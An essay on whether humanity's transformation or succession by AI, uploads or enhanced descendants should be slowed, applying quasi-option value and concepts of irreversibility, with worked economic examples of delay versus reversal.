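# Irreversibility and option value as reasons to slow humanity's transformation

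## The argument that slowness keeps humanity's options open

Technology may one day cause a *transformation*, a change in what human beings are, whether or not the results still count as human. It may also cause a *succession*, in which humanity's place and control pass to other beings, such as AI systems or heavily altered descendants. The *transition* is the process, fast or slow, that leads to either. One common reason to want a slow transition is that nobody knows how good the result would be, the change may be permanent, and a society that waits can still learn more and change its mind.

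The reasoning comes from environmental economics. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, traces it to 1974 work on irreversible decisions by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Economists later applied it to genetically modified crops in Europe, and people who write about technology and the long-term future have since made the same kind of argument.

### Four routes

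In the first route, AI successors take over the work and the decisions, and biological humans dwindle or die out. Some philosophers would welcome this. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if we can make artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources go to them. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* finds earlier versions of the idea in the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

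Merger with machines starts with existing people. Implants first help the brain, then do some of its work, then perhaps most of it. There may be no particular day when anyone could say that the machine had replaced the human.

Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind as software. The scan may destroy the brain, and then the person has no body to go back to.

In heritable enhancement, parents select or edit embryos, and their children pass the changes on. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* sets out the transhumanist view that parents should normally decide which reproductive technologies to use. Transhumanists hope that we or our descendants may become "posthuman", with indefinitely long healthy lives among other gains. Even in an enthusiastic society, heritable enhancement would be fairly slow, because each altered generation has to grow up before it can have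 children.

All four differ from extinction without successors, such as an asteroid might cause, because they leave someone or something in humanity's place. The result could be much better than the present, much worse, or, if the successors have no experiences, empty. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms and billions of emulated minds, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. He expects many people to value that outcome very differently from ordinary extinction. He thinks that whether it counts as the survival of humanity depends on why we care about survival. Someone who wants to conserve existing things of value will look for mental and physical similarity to people now alive, while someone who cares about the quality of the values that govern the future may accept very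 strange descendants, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons".

The argument for keeping options open supports delaying humanity's transformation but leaves room for eventually accepting it, since a permanent ban might throw away something of enormous value. Dying out with no successors can be ruled out forever, because hardly anyone wants to keep that option open.

### Three meanings of "slow"

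People who want a slow transition may want it to start later, or to run at a lower rate, with fewer people changed per year or smaller changes to each person. Or they may want it to move in stages separated by *checkpoints*, which are points fixed in advance where the transition stops unless people decide again to continue.

These can come apart completely. Suppose that destructive uploading becomes available in 2060 and consider three (invented) plans for a world in which everyone is willing to go through with it:

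- **Late:** nobody uploads until 2100, and then everyone does within five years.
- **Gradual:** uploading starts in 2060 at one per cent of the population a year, on a schedule that nobody reviews, and finishes in 2160.
- **Staged:** a thousand volunteers upload in 2060, and the programme then stops for a year. An assembly has to vote before a million more may follow, there is another stop and another vote, and if every vote goes in favour the last person uploads in 2070.

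The late plan buys forty years of study, though none of it on actual uploads, and once it starts there is very little time to notice a mistake. Under the gradual plan, nine people in ten are still biological after a decade, and there is ten years' evidence about the rest. But nothing obliges anyone to look at that evidence, and by 2110 half of humanity has gone through a step that it cannot retrace. The staged plan is over in a tenth of the time that the gradual one takes, and yet it contains the most occasions for stopping. If what we want from slowness is the chance to stop, the plan that finishes in 2070 may well be the most cautious of the three. (It would not be if the serious problems with uploading took thirty years to show.)

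*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes a similar split. Its subject is when to launch superintelligent AI, which need not replace anybody, but the structure carries over. Bostrom separates the time until the technology is ready from any deliberate pause between readiness and full deployment. In many of his scenarios the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because he assumes that safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan becomes a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. This policy combines an early start with the checkpoints of a slower approach.

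### Halting and reversing

A checkpoint gives people a chance to halt, but it does not let them go back. Bergen, who writes on burying radioactive waste deep underground, thinks a technology is properly reversible only if we can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its bad outcomes. A country could stop sending waste to a repository tomorrow and still have no practical way to retrieve the casks it buried decades ago.

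Here a *halt* stops a transition where it stands, and a *reversal* restores the earlier state or something close to it. A halt after the first thousand uploads would leave billions of people as they were, but the thousand who had been uploaded would still have no bodies.

The ability to halt can also erode for social and economic rather than physical reasons. Bergen describes how investments, regulations and professional habits build up around a technology until switching to anything else is no longer realistic. This is a form of *lock-in*, the state in which values, institutions or power arrangements persist because nobody can or will change them.

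The argument for slowness works only if the transition can't be reversed but can be stopped, at least for a while. If it could be reversed, we could try the change and go back if we disliked it. Slowness also preserves no option if the transition can't be stopped at any point.

### The premises

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody now knows how good or bad the outcome would be.
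2. Once the change has happened, nobody can undo it, or only at a cost that rules this out in practice.
3. Waiting brings information that bears on whether to go ahead.
4. When the information arrives, someone will be able and willing to act on it.
5. Waiting costs less than the option is worth.

So humanity should slow the change.

Premise (1) involves two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to miss. We might not know whether an upload has any experiences, which is a factual question. We might also not know whether a world of happy artificial creatures is a good replacement for us, even if we knew all the facts. Shiller and someone who wants to conserve humanity as it now exists could agree on every fact and still disagree about that. More laboratory work will not settle such a dispute, although more reflection might.

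The obstacle behind premise (2) can be physical, such as a destroyed brain, or political, such as when every institution with the power to order a return consists of people who like the new arrangement. The political obstacle may be just as hard to overcome.

The economics matters most for premise (3). The OECD chapter states that if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". The gain in question is *quasi-option value*, the extra value of not committing now that comes from being able to decide later with better information. *Simple option value*, the value of being able to act later rather than now or never, exists even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Some information comes with time or study, without anyone starting the change (*learning by waiting*), and some comes only from carrying out part of the change (*learning by doing*). If the important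 facts about uploading can be learned only by doing, premise (3) fails for a policy of pure delay, and the argument can at most support starting small and pausing to examine the results.

Economists can often take premise (4) for granted. In the OECD chapter's standard example, the owner of a forest who waits to decide whether to clear it for farmland also makes the later choice, and picks the better use of the land once its value is known. Humanity has no such single owner. Those who decide in fifty years will be different people, possibly altered ones, whose careers and fortunes depend on continuing the transformation. Bostrom says the value of his own safety tests depends crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results change what they do. Similarly, Bergen uses a definition from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, under which a reversible decision process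 requires a willingness to question earlier decisions, in addition to any technical means of changing them.

That leaves the price. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom an advanced technology might have saved. His simplest calculation supposes that people now alive have 40 more years on average, and would have about 1,400 if a superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever

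(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. I would not lean on that figure as a verdict on waiting, some readers will say, and they would be right: the calculation compares launching now with never launching, and it counts only people who already exist. Once Bostrom lets safety improve over time, some delay often comes out best, typically a single-digit number of years. He also notes that very long delays can be optimal for someone who gives weight to all future generations. So premise (5) depends heavily on whose losses we count, and two people who accept everything else in the argument could differ by centuries over how long to wait.

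The conclusion is also vaguer than it looks, because "slow" could still have any of its three meanings. The premises support only slowness that provides the information before the commitment is made. A lower rate of change with no reviews might provide very little of it in time.

### A rival view and a test

Some people want a slow transition for reasons that have little to do with stopping it. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the replacement of humanity by superior AI, but accepts an "extremely gradual" improvement in which each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, and nobody is replaced at any particular instant. It compares this to our evolution from apes. The continuity between parents and children seems to make the gradual path acceptable.

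*Enhancement and obsolescence* gives a more practical reason for slowness. If enhancements improve quickly, each cohort of enhanced people risks losing out to the next in the competition for jobs and other social goods, and a person could be obsolete by their early twenties. The paper treats this as a reason to prohibit some enhancements altogether. But the harm comes from the speed of improvement, so a slower pace would reduce it even if nobody could stop the process. Anyone who values humanity as it is also has a simpler reason to prefer a late start, since what they value would last longer.

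Comparing two hypothetical transitions that differ only in speed separates these views from the option argument. One lasts ten years and the other two hundred, but both end in the same place and nobody can stop either. Someone who values slowness only because it preserves a chance to stop has no reason to prefer the longer one. Someone who still prefers it must value something else about it, and someone whose preference merely weakens probably holds both views.

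The chance of stopping should be fixed at zero, because if there is any chance of a halt, a slow transition may leave more to save when it happens. "Stopping" also has to include changing course. A society that cannot call off uploading but can still switch to a better scanning method has kept an option, and slowness might give it time to use that option.

Some positions, such as the requirement that each generation endorse the next, are hard to classify without knowing what power comes with them. If a generation can end the process by withholding its endorsement, the requirement is a checkpoint, and much of its appeal may be option value. If the process would continue regardless, endorsement has to matter in itself, as a fact about how the generations relate to one another.

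## What makes a change to humanity irreversible

According to premise (2), nobody can undo the change once it has happened. Read literally, that is true of everything. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a couple who go on holiday to Greece one July and can never spend that July somewhere else. He argues that any act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, because time runs only one way. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, point out, conversely, that somebody with enough time, energy and resources could in principle undo the effects of any change, so in that sense nothing is irreversible.

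People who call a change irreversible often don't say in what sense they mean it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility was an important concept, and reports that 74.7 per cent of them gave no definition. It identifies two senses in use. A change may be irreversible on a time scale that people care about, such as a few centuries, even though nature would eventually reverse it, or it may be permanent, like an extinction. The claim "We could never go back to being human" could have either meaning, and the difference may not matter to someone planning for the next two hundred years.

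### Lost flexibility and lost things

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. In thermodynamics, as Buhr and colleagues explain, irreversibility is a neutral property of practically every real process, so it can't distinguish uploading from an everyday process like boiling an egg. A doctor who calls kidney damage irreversible means that no available treatment will restore the lost function, and also conveys that this is bad. In economics the word usually applies to spending. A firm can withdraw its money from a bank account, but if it buys office computers and regrets it, it can resell them only for much less than it paid.

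Sunstein finds two conceptions of irreversibility in environmentalists' concerns. The first comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. A forest owner who preserves the forest can still fell it next year, but one who fells it can't get it back on any time scale that matters to them. The second comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something that has no substitute. Someone who mourns the extinction of a species of tiger thinks that something unique has gone and that money would be the wrong kind of compensation. Sunstein adds that unique things needn't be infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect a beach and take only some of the possible precautions for their own children.

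Both conceptions apply to humanity, but they support different conclusions. If biological human life is irreplaceable, its loss counts against a transformation whenever it happens, even if everyone already knows all the relevant facts and nobody will ever regret it. The option argument instead depends on a loss of flexibility, which matters because we might later learn that we chose wrongly. So if humanity is unique, we have a reason to preserve it, and a mistake may be worse, but it doesn't follow that delay has any quasi-option value.

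Permanence is also not bad in itself. Sunstein observes that nobody takes special precautions to avoid losing wisdom teeth, although they never grow back. Pols and Romijn mention education as an irreversible change that usually does people good.

### Irreversible for whom

An earlier paper by the same two researchers has a more exact definition. According to Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, a change is irreversible for some party X if and only if it meets three conditions:

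- X can expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
- X does not have, and cannot acquire, the capacities and resources to undo them.
- The effects include the loss of something that X has reason to think has no substitute, or the creation of something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

A change can be irreversible for one person, a village or the whole of humanity. For example, the Tanzanian government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country will get the land back, but a farmer who used to work it will be dead by then, so for the farmer the lease is irreversible. A change like this is called "locally irreversible". A change is "universally irreversible" if all of humanity together could not reverse it.

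Whether succession by AI is irreversible depends on whose ability to reverse it counts. If AI systems take over and the remaining humans lose all influence, humans could not reverse the succession, but the AI systems perhaps could. If they could, the succession would be irreversible only for humans. That may be bad enough for someone deciding today, because an option held only by beings with different aims is worth much less to us than one we hold ourselves.

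Whether a change is irreversible also depends on what counts as a substitute. In the 2017 paper's example, if you break a friend's snail tongs and buy new ones, the friend has lost nothing they cared about. But a community whose sacred grove has been cut down won't accept a new plantation as the same thing, and the birth of one baby does not reverse the murder of another. Anyone who says that humanity could come back after a transformation therefore has to say whether they mean the old humanity itself or something that functions like it.

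### Five obstacles

What stops people from undoing a change can be of at least five kinds.

| Obstacle | Why the change stays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | No available process restores the earlier state, whatever anyone spends | A scan destroys the only brain that held a memory and fails to record it |
| Economic | A process exists, but it costs more than the people who want it can pay | Farms and hospitals for biological humans closed decades ago |
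| Political | People want the reversal and could afford it, but those with the power to order it refuse or cannot agree | A government of uploads bans the construction of new bodies |
| Moral | Undoing the change would kill or seriously harm those it created or altered | A return to the old world requires switching off a billion minds |
| Motivational | Nobody left wants the earlier state back | Every living person prefers enhanced life |

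Most of these obstacles can weaken with time, though for different reasons. New technology can remove a physical obstacle if the necessary information still exists somewhere. Supporters of "de-extinction" claim that it can overcome even the loss of a species, and Buhr and colleagues cite such attempts as a sign that irreversibility may depend on human motivation and the technology of the day. But no technology can recover information that nothing has preserved, and records decay, so a physical obstacle can also become permanent before anyone invents a way to remove it.

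Economic obstacles to reversal shrink when techniques get cheaper or societies get richer. They grow when a society comes to depend on the new arrangement, or when the change itself leaves people poorer. Pols and Romijn describe a community that suffers a lasting financial setback and can then no longer afford to reverse other harms, even though those harms have not got worse. Ecologists call a similar effect hysteresis. A system that has tipped into a new state may stay there after the cause goes away, and people may have to push conditions far back past the original threshold to restore the old one. A civilisation that let its last medical schools close could not restart medicine for biological humans just by reopening one.

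Political obstacles are the hardest to predict, since one may disappear at the next election and another may last for centuries. Motivational obstacles can build up even before a project is complete. Sunstein discusses a judgment by Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals court judge, who argued that administrators are less likely to destroy a nearly completed project than one they have just started, perhaps because of an instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". People can change their minds back, but a further problem is whether we should trust preferences that the change to humanity itself produced.

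The moral obstacle to reversing a change usually grows as the change creates more beings who would suffer from the reversal. It can weaken if those beings agree to it, if somebody finds a harmless way to do it, or if the beings live out their lives and nobody creates more.

### Edits, uploads and an implant

Whether a heritable edit is reversible depends on whether we consider a family or a population. A woman might dislike an inherited edit that her great-grandparents chose. With good enough technology, a clinic could restore the original sequence in her embryos, and her descendants through those embryos would be free of the edit. The change is therefore reversible within her lineage with some medical treatment, even if nobody can remove it from every cell in her own body.

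Suppose a million people start life with an edit on both copies of a gene. They and their descendants have two children each, always with partners who lack the edit. All two million children in the next generation carry one copy. From then on, each carrier passes it to half of their children on average, so the number of carriers stays at about two million. But by the fifth generation those carriers are spread among 32 million descendants, and only a genetic test can identify them. To remove the edit, a country would have to test all 32 million, then persuade or force nearly every carrier who wanted children to use the clinic. If the edit helped its carriers have more children, the number of carriers would also grow.

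All of this is physically possible, but the tests would be expensive, a compulsory programme would be politically difficult, and forcing medical treatment on people who want to have children would harm them. A voluntary programme would avoid most of that harm but leave some copies of the edit behind. That might count as a reversal if the goal is only to make the edit rare, but not if the goal is to ensure that it can't spread again from a single copy.

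Destructive uploading seems to pose a much clearer physical obstacle to reversal because it destroys the brain, but the scan is supposed to hold enough detail to run the mind, and a later society might be able to use it to build a new brain and body. Whether that would reverse the upload depends on our view of personal identity. If a person survives the move into software because her pattern of memory and character survives, she presumably survives the move back. If instead the scan killed her and started a copy, the rebuilt human is another copy and the original woman is still dead. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that some losses are irreparable because whatever can be done "is not enough", or because outsiders can never know whether it is. Uploading would fit this description well, because the rebuilt woman would remember her old life and insist that she was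 back whichever theory was true. Nobody could check whether the scan had missed something, either, because the original brain would be gone.

Even if the physical problem of rebuilding the woman is solved, someone still has to decide what to do with the software. If it keeps running after she wakes up, there are two of her, and deleting it raises a moral problem.

Even an implant that surgeons can take out may change a person in ways that removal doesn't undo. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook reported in 2023 on a woman with epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of coming seizures. Surgeons removed it against her wishes after the company running the trial ran out of money, and she described the removal as losing part of herself. One patient's account can't establish how common this reaction is, and part of what she lost was a useful warning. Still, the operation gave her back roughly the brain she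 had before, and she experienced that as a new injury. She had become someone who lived with the device, and that person's interests were now at stake.

The case also shows that other people can impose a reversal on someone. The implant could physically be removed, and the shortage of money pushed towards removal. From the woman's point of view, the removal was the irreversible event, because she had no means of getting the implant back. If people ten or twenty years into a merger with machines react as she did, there could be a serious moral obstacle to reversing the merger even if it were technically possible.

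### Minds that someone would have to switch off

Digital minds would be physically very easy to eliminate by cutting the power. But if they have experiences and want to go on living, doing this to a billion of them would be killing on an unprecedented scale, and a society with anything like ordinary morality could not treat it as an acceptable way to reverse the change. Anyone who accepts Shiller's reasons for creating artificial successors should find it very hard to justify switching them off.

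The moral obstacle to switching off humanity's digital successors depends on whether they have experiences and how good those experiences are. Switching them off arguably harms nobody if they have no experiences, and might even be a kindness if they suffer constantly. So the obstacle may be smallest in some of the cases where we would most want to go back. This is reassuring only if people can tell which case they are in. If they can't tell whether the successors are conscious, they might keep a civilisation of unconscious machines running for centuries for fear of committing mass murder, or switch off a happy one by mistake. And the obstacle remains in full for someone who agrees that the digital minds live well but still wants the human world back.

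There are gentler methods than deletion. An operator could save each mind and pause it so that somebody could restart it later, although a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to tell apart from death. Society could also stop making new minds and let the existing ones carry on. With edited humans, this would largely solve the problem within about a century, because people die. Digital minds may never die out, because software doesn't have to age.

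Whether a society can reverse the creation of digital minds depends heavily on how many there are. A country with only a thousand could keep them running for as long as they want to live, make no more, and otherwise return to something close to its earlier state. This would avoid the moral problem of shutting them down, and the electricity would cost little. Once there are a billion, with jobs, property and perhaps votes, there may be no way to restore the old world around them. Because software can be copied quickly, a society could go from a thousand digital minds to a billion much faster than any population of edited humans could grow.

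However, a moral obstacle restrains only those who care about it. A ruthless government could still cut the power, and a decent one might do so in an emergency. Calling the succession irreversible in such a case would be misleading without adding that the reason is the loss of life that reversing it would cause.

### Humans grown from stored genomes

Suppose humans die out, but the machines that succeed them store the genomes of a few million people and use them some centuries later to grow a new human population. Biologically, this would reverse the extinction almost completely, because the new children would be members of our species with something like our old genetic variety.

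They would also have no human parents. They would learn to talk from machines or recordings, and nobody would pass on the habits and stories that people learn by living together. Pols and Romijn give a language that dies with its last speaker as an example of a universally irreversible change. Archives could help, since the children might learn English from films, but much of any culture is never recorded. Sunstein mentions a view in environmental ethics that a wild river has value because of its origins and history, so an artificial watercourse would be no substitute for it. By the same reasoning, the new humans might be no substitute for us.

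I doubt that this settles the matter for everyone. A sceptic could reply that human culture was always going to change beyond recognition, and that in a few thousand years the new population would have rich traditions of its own. That might be a good enough reversal for someone who mainly wants there to be human beings who live well. But if the aim is for our own traditions to continue, the physical obstacle would remain however well the new humans did, because nothing preserved what they would need to carry those traditions on. In either case, any reversal would depend on whether the machines ever chose to open the file.

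### What "practically" covers

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) makes irreversibility central to its account of "transformative AI". Earlier writers had used that term for AI whose effects might be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, without making clear what would count as comparable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformation and propose that at every level the change must be *practically irreversible*, meaning that by the time it has occurred, it "cannot be reversed given the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group".

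This condition is weaker than it may seem because it refers to a particular time, and later inventions don't count. Destructive uploading could be practically irreversible in 2080 and still have a remedy by 2200.

The phrase "any motivated group" is harder to interpret. It may refer to a hypothetical group that wants the change undone. On that reading, a world in which everybody happily wears a removable implant has not changed irreversibly, because a group that wanted to remove the implants could do so. But the phrase may cover only groups that actually exist. Then, if no group wants the implants removed, the change is practically irreversible, however easy the surgery would be. The two readings differ on whether a lack of motivation is enough to make a change irreversible.

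Their examples also involve different obstacles. They say that trying to eliminate electricity would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, because health care and international trade depend on it. Engineers could shut down the power stations, so the obstacle is mainly the resulting harm. With nuclear weapons, the obstacle is partly physical and partly political. States could dismantle every warhead, but nobody can make the world forget how to build one, and each state would have to trust the others not to start again. They also mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as an example of lock-in. Any typist can easily switch to another layout, but moving everyone would mean replacing equipment and retraining people all over the world, for a benefit that few of them have asked for.

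So "practically" covers at least four of the five obstacles, and all five if only existing groups count. This does little harm if the aim is to pick out very large changes, but it is less satisfactory in an argument about whether to wait, where the difficulty of reversal matters. Sunstein remarks that people planning to marry have reason to do far more to keep their flexibility beforehand if divorce is difficult than if it is easy. Likewise, a transformation that we could reverse by spending a tenth of the world's income over ten years deserves more caution than one we could reverse for nothing, and less than one whose reversal would kill a billion people. There is no particular level of difficulty at which a change suddenly becomes irreversible and the argument for delay begins to apply.

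To choose precautions, we need to know what would make uploading hard to reverse, as well as how hard reversing it would be. If the obstacle is physical, researchers could look for a scanning method that leaves the brain alive. If it is economic, the programme could set money aside to keep hospitals and farms going for people who stay biological. A political obstacle might require an outside body with the authority to order a return, and a moral one might require keeping the number of new minds small. Hardly any of these precautions would help if the obstacle were that nobody would want to go back.

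## How quasi-option value is calculated

Economists first worked out the value of flexibility for land rather than people, in the extreme case where nobody can undo the change at any price. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) distinguishes ordinary pollution from the loss of a whole environment, such as clear-cutting a redwood forest or building a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that uncertainty about environmental costs is, in some important cases, a reason to restrict the activity that causes them. Claude Henry published two articles on the problem the same year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry 1974) and another whose title included "irreversibility effect", the phrase economists still use for the result.

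In these models, a planner can develop a tract of wild land now or later, and development is irreversible. The planner has a fair idea of what farms or dams would earn but doesn't know what the wild plants might be worth, which researchers will discover before the later date.

A planner who ignores the coming research and uses the average value of the plants will develop the land too readily. That average includes the cases in which the plants are worthless, but a planner who waits will find out if they are and can develop the land then, so those cases should count less heavily against waiting. The argument assumes that the planner learns the plants' value by studying them while waiting, not by clearing the land.

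Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, put numbers on a partly real case. A wild relative of maize grows in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. It lives for more than one year and resists several serious viruses, so plant breeders might use it to create a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving its habitat had a one-in-four chance of bringing any benefit. On average, preservation was worth $0.763 billion a year in the future and development $3.111 billion, so the planner should expect to develop in the end. Yet the quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion. Developing at once made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. A planner who ignored the research would have gone ahead for any immediate advantage at all. (They admit to "cheating" a little, since somebody had already found the plant.)

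Fisher and Hanemann's planner doesn't have to dislike risk. A risk-averse person turns down an even bet to win or lose £100, while a risk-neutral person doesn't mind either way. The planner can be risk-neutral, caring only about average benefits, and still gain from being able to choose again after learning more. Someone who knows the facts can do at least as well in every possible case as someone who had to pick one plan in ignorance, and so does at least as well on average. Mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality. Even people who are comfortable with risk therefore have a reason to delay a transformation if they expect to learn more and can still go ahead later.

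### Traeger's notation

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the calculation for two periods. A decision-maker can make an irreversible change in the first period, or wait and choose again in the second.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂ | The choices in periods 1 and 2: 1 means that the change is in place and 0 means that it is not. If *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ has to be 1 as well. |
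| θ | The unknown fact that determines how good the change is |
| *u*₁, *u*₂ | Welfare in period 1 and in period 2 |
| E | The average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities |
| max | The best result available from the choice of *x*₂ |
| *V* | Total value over both periods |

The number in brackets after *V* is the first choice, so *V*(0) is the value of not making the change now. A small letter shows what the decision-maker can do afterwards:

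- *V*ˡ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[max *u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]. The letter *l* is for learning. The decision-maker waits, finds out θ, and then chooses.
- *V*ᵖ(0) = *u*₁(0) + max E[*u*₂(0, *x*₂, θ)]. The letter *p* is for postponement. The decision-maker can still make the change in period 2, but knows no more about θ than before.
- *V*ⁿ(0) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, θ)]. The letter *n* is for now or never. Not making the change now means never making it.

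The only difference between *V*ˡ(0) and *V*ᵖ(0) is the order of "E" and "max". With learning, the decision-maker picks the best action for each value of θ, and we average the results. Without learning, the decision-maker has to pick the single action that is best on average across all values of θ.

Making the change now is worth *V*(1) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, θ)] in all three situations, because no choice remains afterwards. The quantities we need are then:

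- NPV = *V*(1) − *V*ⁿ(0), the net present value, which compares acting now with never acting.
- QOV = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0), the quasi-option value, which is what learning adds for someone who waits.
- SOV = *V*ᵖ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0), the simple option value, which is what a second chance adds even if nobody learns anything.

Traeger proves that it is strictly better to act now if and only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

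If we add QOV and SOV, *V*ᵖ(0) cancels and leaves *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ⁿ(0). So under the rule, acting now has to be worth more than waiting with the prospect of an answer. The rule is useful because it separates the two reasons for waiting.

Sometimes neither SOV nor QOV is enough alone to justify waiting, but the two together are. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its NPV is 1. If β is what one unit in the next period is worth today, SOV is β and QOV is half of β. When β is 0.9, SOV is 0.9 and QOV is 0.45. Each is smaller than the NPV, but they add up to 1.35, so the decision-maker should wait. If the decision-maker is more impatient and β is 0.5, they add up to only 0.75, and it is better to start now.

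### A transformation worth plus or minus 100

Now let the change be a transformation of humanity that nobody can undo. It brings a benefit of 10 at once, perhaps because it cures people who would otherwise die in the first period. In the second period it turns out to be worth either +100, with probability 0.6, or −100, with probability 0.4. Staying as we are is worth 0 throughout. (All the numbers are invented.)

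- Acting now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 30. Never acting is worth 0, so NPV is 30.
- Waiting without learning is worth 20. Humanity loses the early 10 and then goes ahead anyway, because the gamble is still worth 20 on average. So SOV is 20.
- Waiting with full learning is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, because humanity goes ahead only if the news is good. So QOV is 60 − 20 = 40.

QOV and SOV add up to 60, which is more than the 30 from acting now, so humanity should wait, but only because of what it would learn. If the second period brought no news, waiting would be worth only 20, because humanity would lose the early benefit. The QOV of 40 is the loss of 100 that a well-informed humanity avoids, multiplied by the 0.4 chance of facing it.

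An earlier note by Fisher and Hanemann, *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985), describes quasi-option value as a "shadow tax" on development. A planner who can't work out the value of learning in full could subtract this tax of 40 from the 30 that acting now is worth, compare the resulting −10 with the 20 from waiting in ignorance, and correctly choose to wait.

The answer depends heavily on how likely a good outcome is:

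| Chance of a good outcome | Acting now | Waiting and learning | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Quasi-option value is greatest at even odds, when new information is most useful, and shrinks as people become more certain of either outcome. If no new information were coming, humanity should act now whenever the chance of a good outcome was above 45 per cent, but that threshold rises to 90 per cent if waiting would fully resolve the uncertainty. Someone who thinks a transformation would probably go well could therefore still be right to oppose starting it today.

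Waiting can be worthwhile even if the research is imperfect. Say the research is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the correct answer is favourable or unfavourable. If humanity goes ahead only after a favourable report, it gets +100 with probability 0.48 and −100 with probability 0.08, so waiting is worth 40. This is less than the 60 from perfect research but more than the 30 from acting now. Acting now is better if the research is right less than 70 per cent of the time.

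Acting now can still be the better choice when quasi-option value is positive. If the early benefit were 50 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 70 and humanity should go ahead, even though QOV would still be 40. The economist Freeman had argued that QOV could be negative. In the 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann reply that he had confused QOV, which can't be negative, with the overall advantage of preservation, which can. They quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

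In the same example, waiting is also better than a permanent ban. If the chance of a good outcome were only 30 per cent, acting now would lose 30 on average, and a government that had to decide once and for all would forbid the transformation. But waiting is worth 30, because it keeps the 30 per cent chance of gaining 100. In the OECD chapter's forest example, too, waiting is better than promising to preserve the forest forever, as long as later news might favour development.

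If waiting has already been valued at 60, adding another 40 for quasi-option value counts the same benefit twice. The chapter quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues on this point. Quasi-option value measures how much better a decision becomes when the decision-maker plans to use what they learn. It is not a separate benefit people get from a forest, like walks or clean water, and someone who already plans to use what they learn doesn't need to calculate it.

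### When the change can be undone at a cost

The calculation so far treats the transformation as completely irreversible. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) describes a definition of flexibility that allows for degrees, in which one position is more flexible than another if a decision-maker can move from it to a wider range of positions at the same cost. Suppose, then, that humanity can undo the transformation at a cost *k* once it knows the truth, and that doing so restores the value of 0.

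Humanity will undo the change only if it turns out badly, and only if *k* is less than the 100 that it would otherwise lose. Acting now is then worth

10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × *k* = 70 − 0.4*k*.

Waiting is still worth 60, so acting now is better whenever *k* is below 25. When *k* is 25, the early benefit of 10 equals the expected cost of reversal, 0.4 × 25. If reversal costs 10, acting now is worth 66, which is 6 more than waiting. If it costs 75, acting now is worth 40, which is 20 less than waiting. Above 100, reversal is not worthwhile, and the value of acting now goes back to 30.

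If reversal is free, acting now is worth 10 more than waiting, whatever the chance of a bad outcome. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* likewise argues that uncertainty doesn't affect when a firm invests if the investment is reversible.

Easy reversal is therefore a reason to act sooner. Delay and reversibility are partly substitutes, since each protects people from being stuck with a bad outcome. If *k* is 75, people who want an early transformation could fund better ways to reverse it instead of arguing about the odds that it will be good. Reducing *k* to 15 would make acting now worth 64 and remove the case for delay, even if nobody had learned anything new about whether the transformation was good. Someone who campaigns for both a long delay and an expensive programme to make the change reversible may therefore be asking for much the same protection twice.

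Delay and reversal are not perfect substitutes, because delay keeps humanity out of the bad state, while reversal takes resources to leave it. The formula also assumes that people discover the mistake before it has done any harm. If half of the loss of 100 has already happened by the time anyone can reverse the change, acting now is worth 50 − 0.4*k*, which is less than 60 even if *k* is zero. Easy reversal might therefore be a poor replacement for waiting when a transformation's faults appear slowly.

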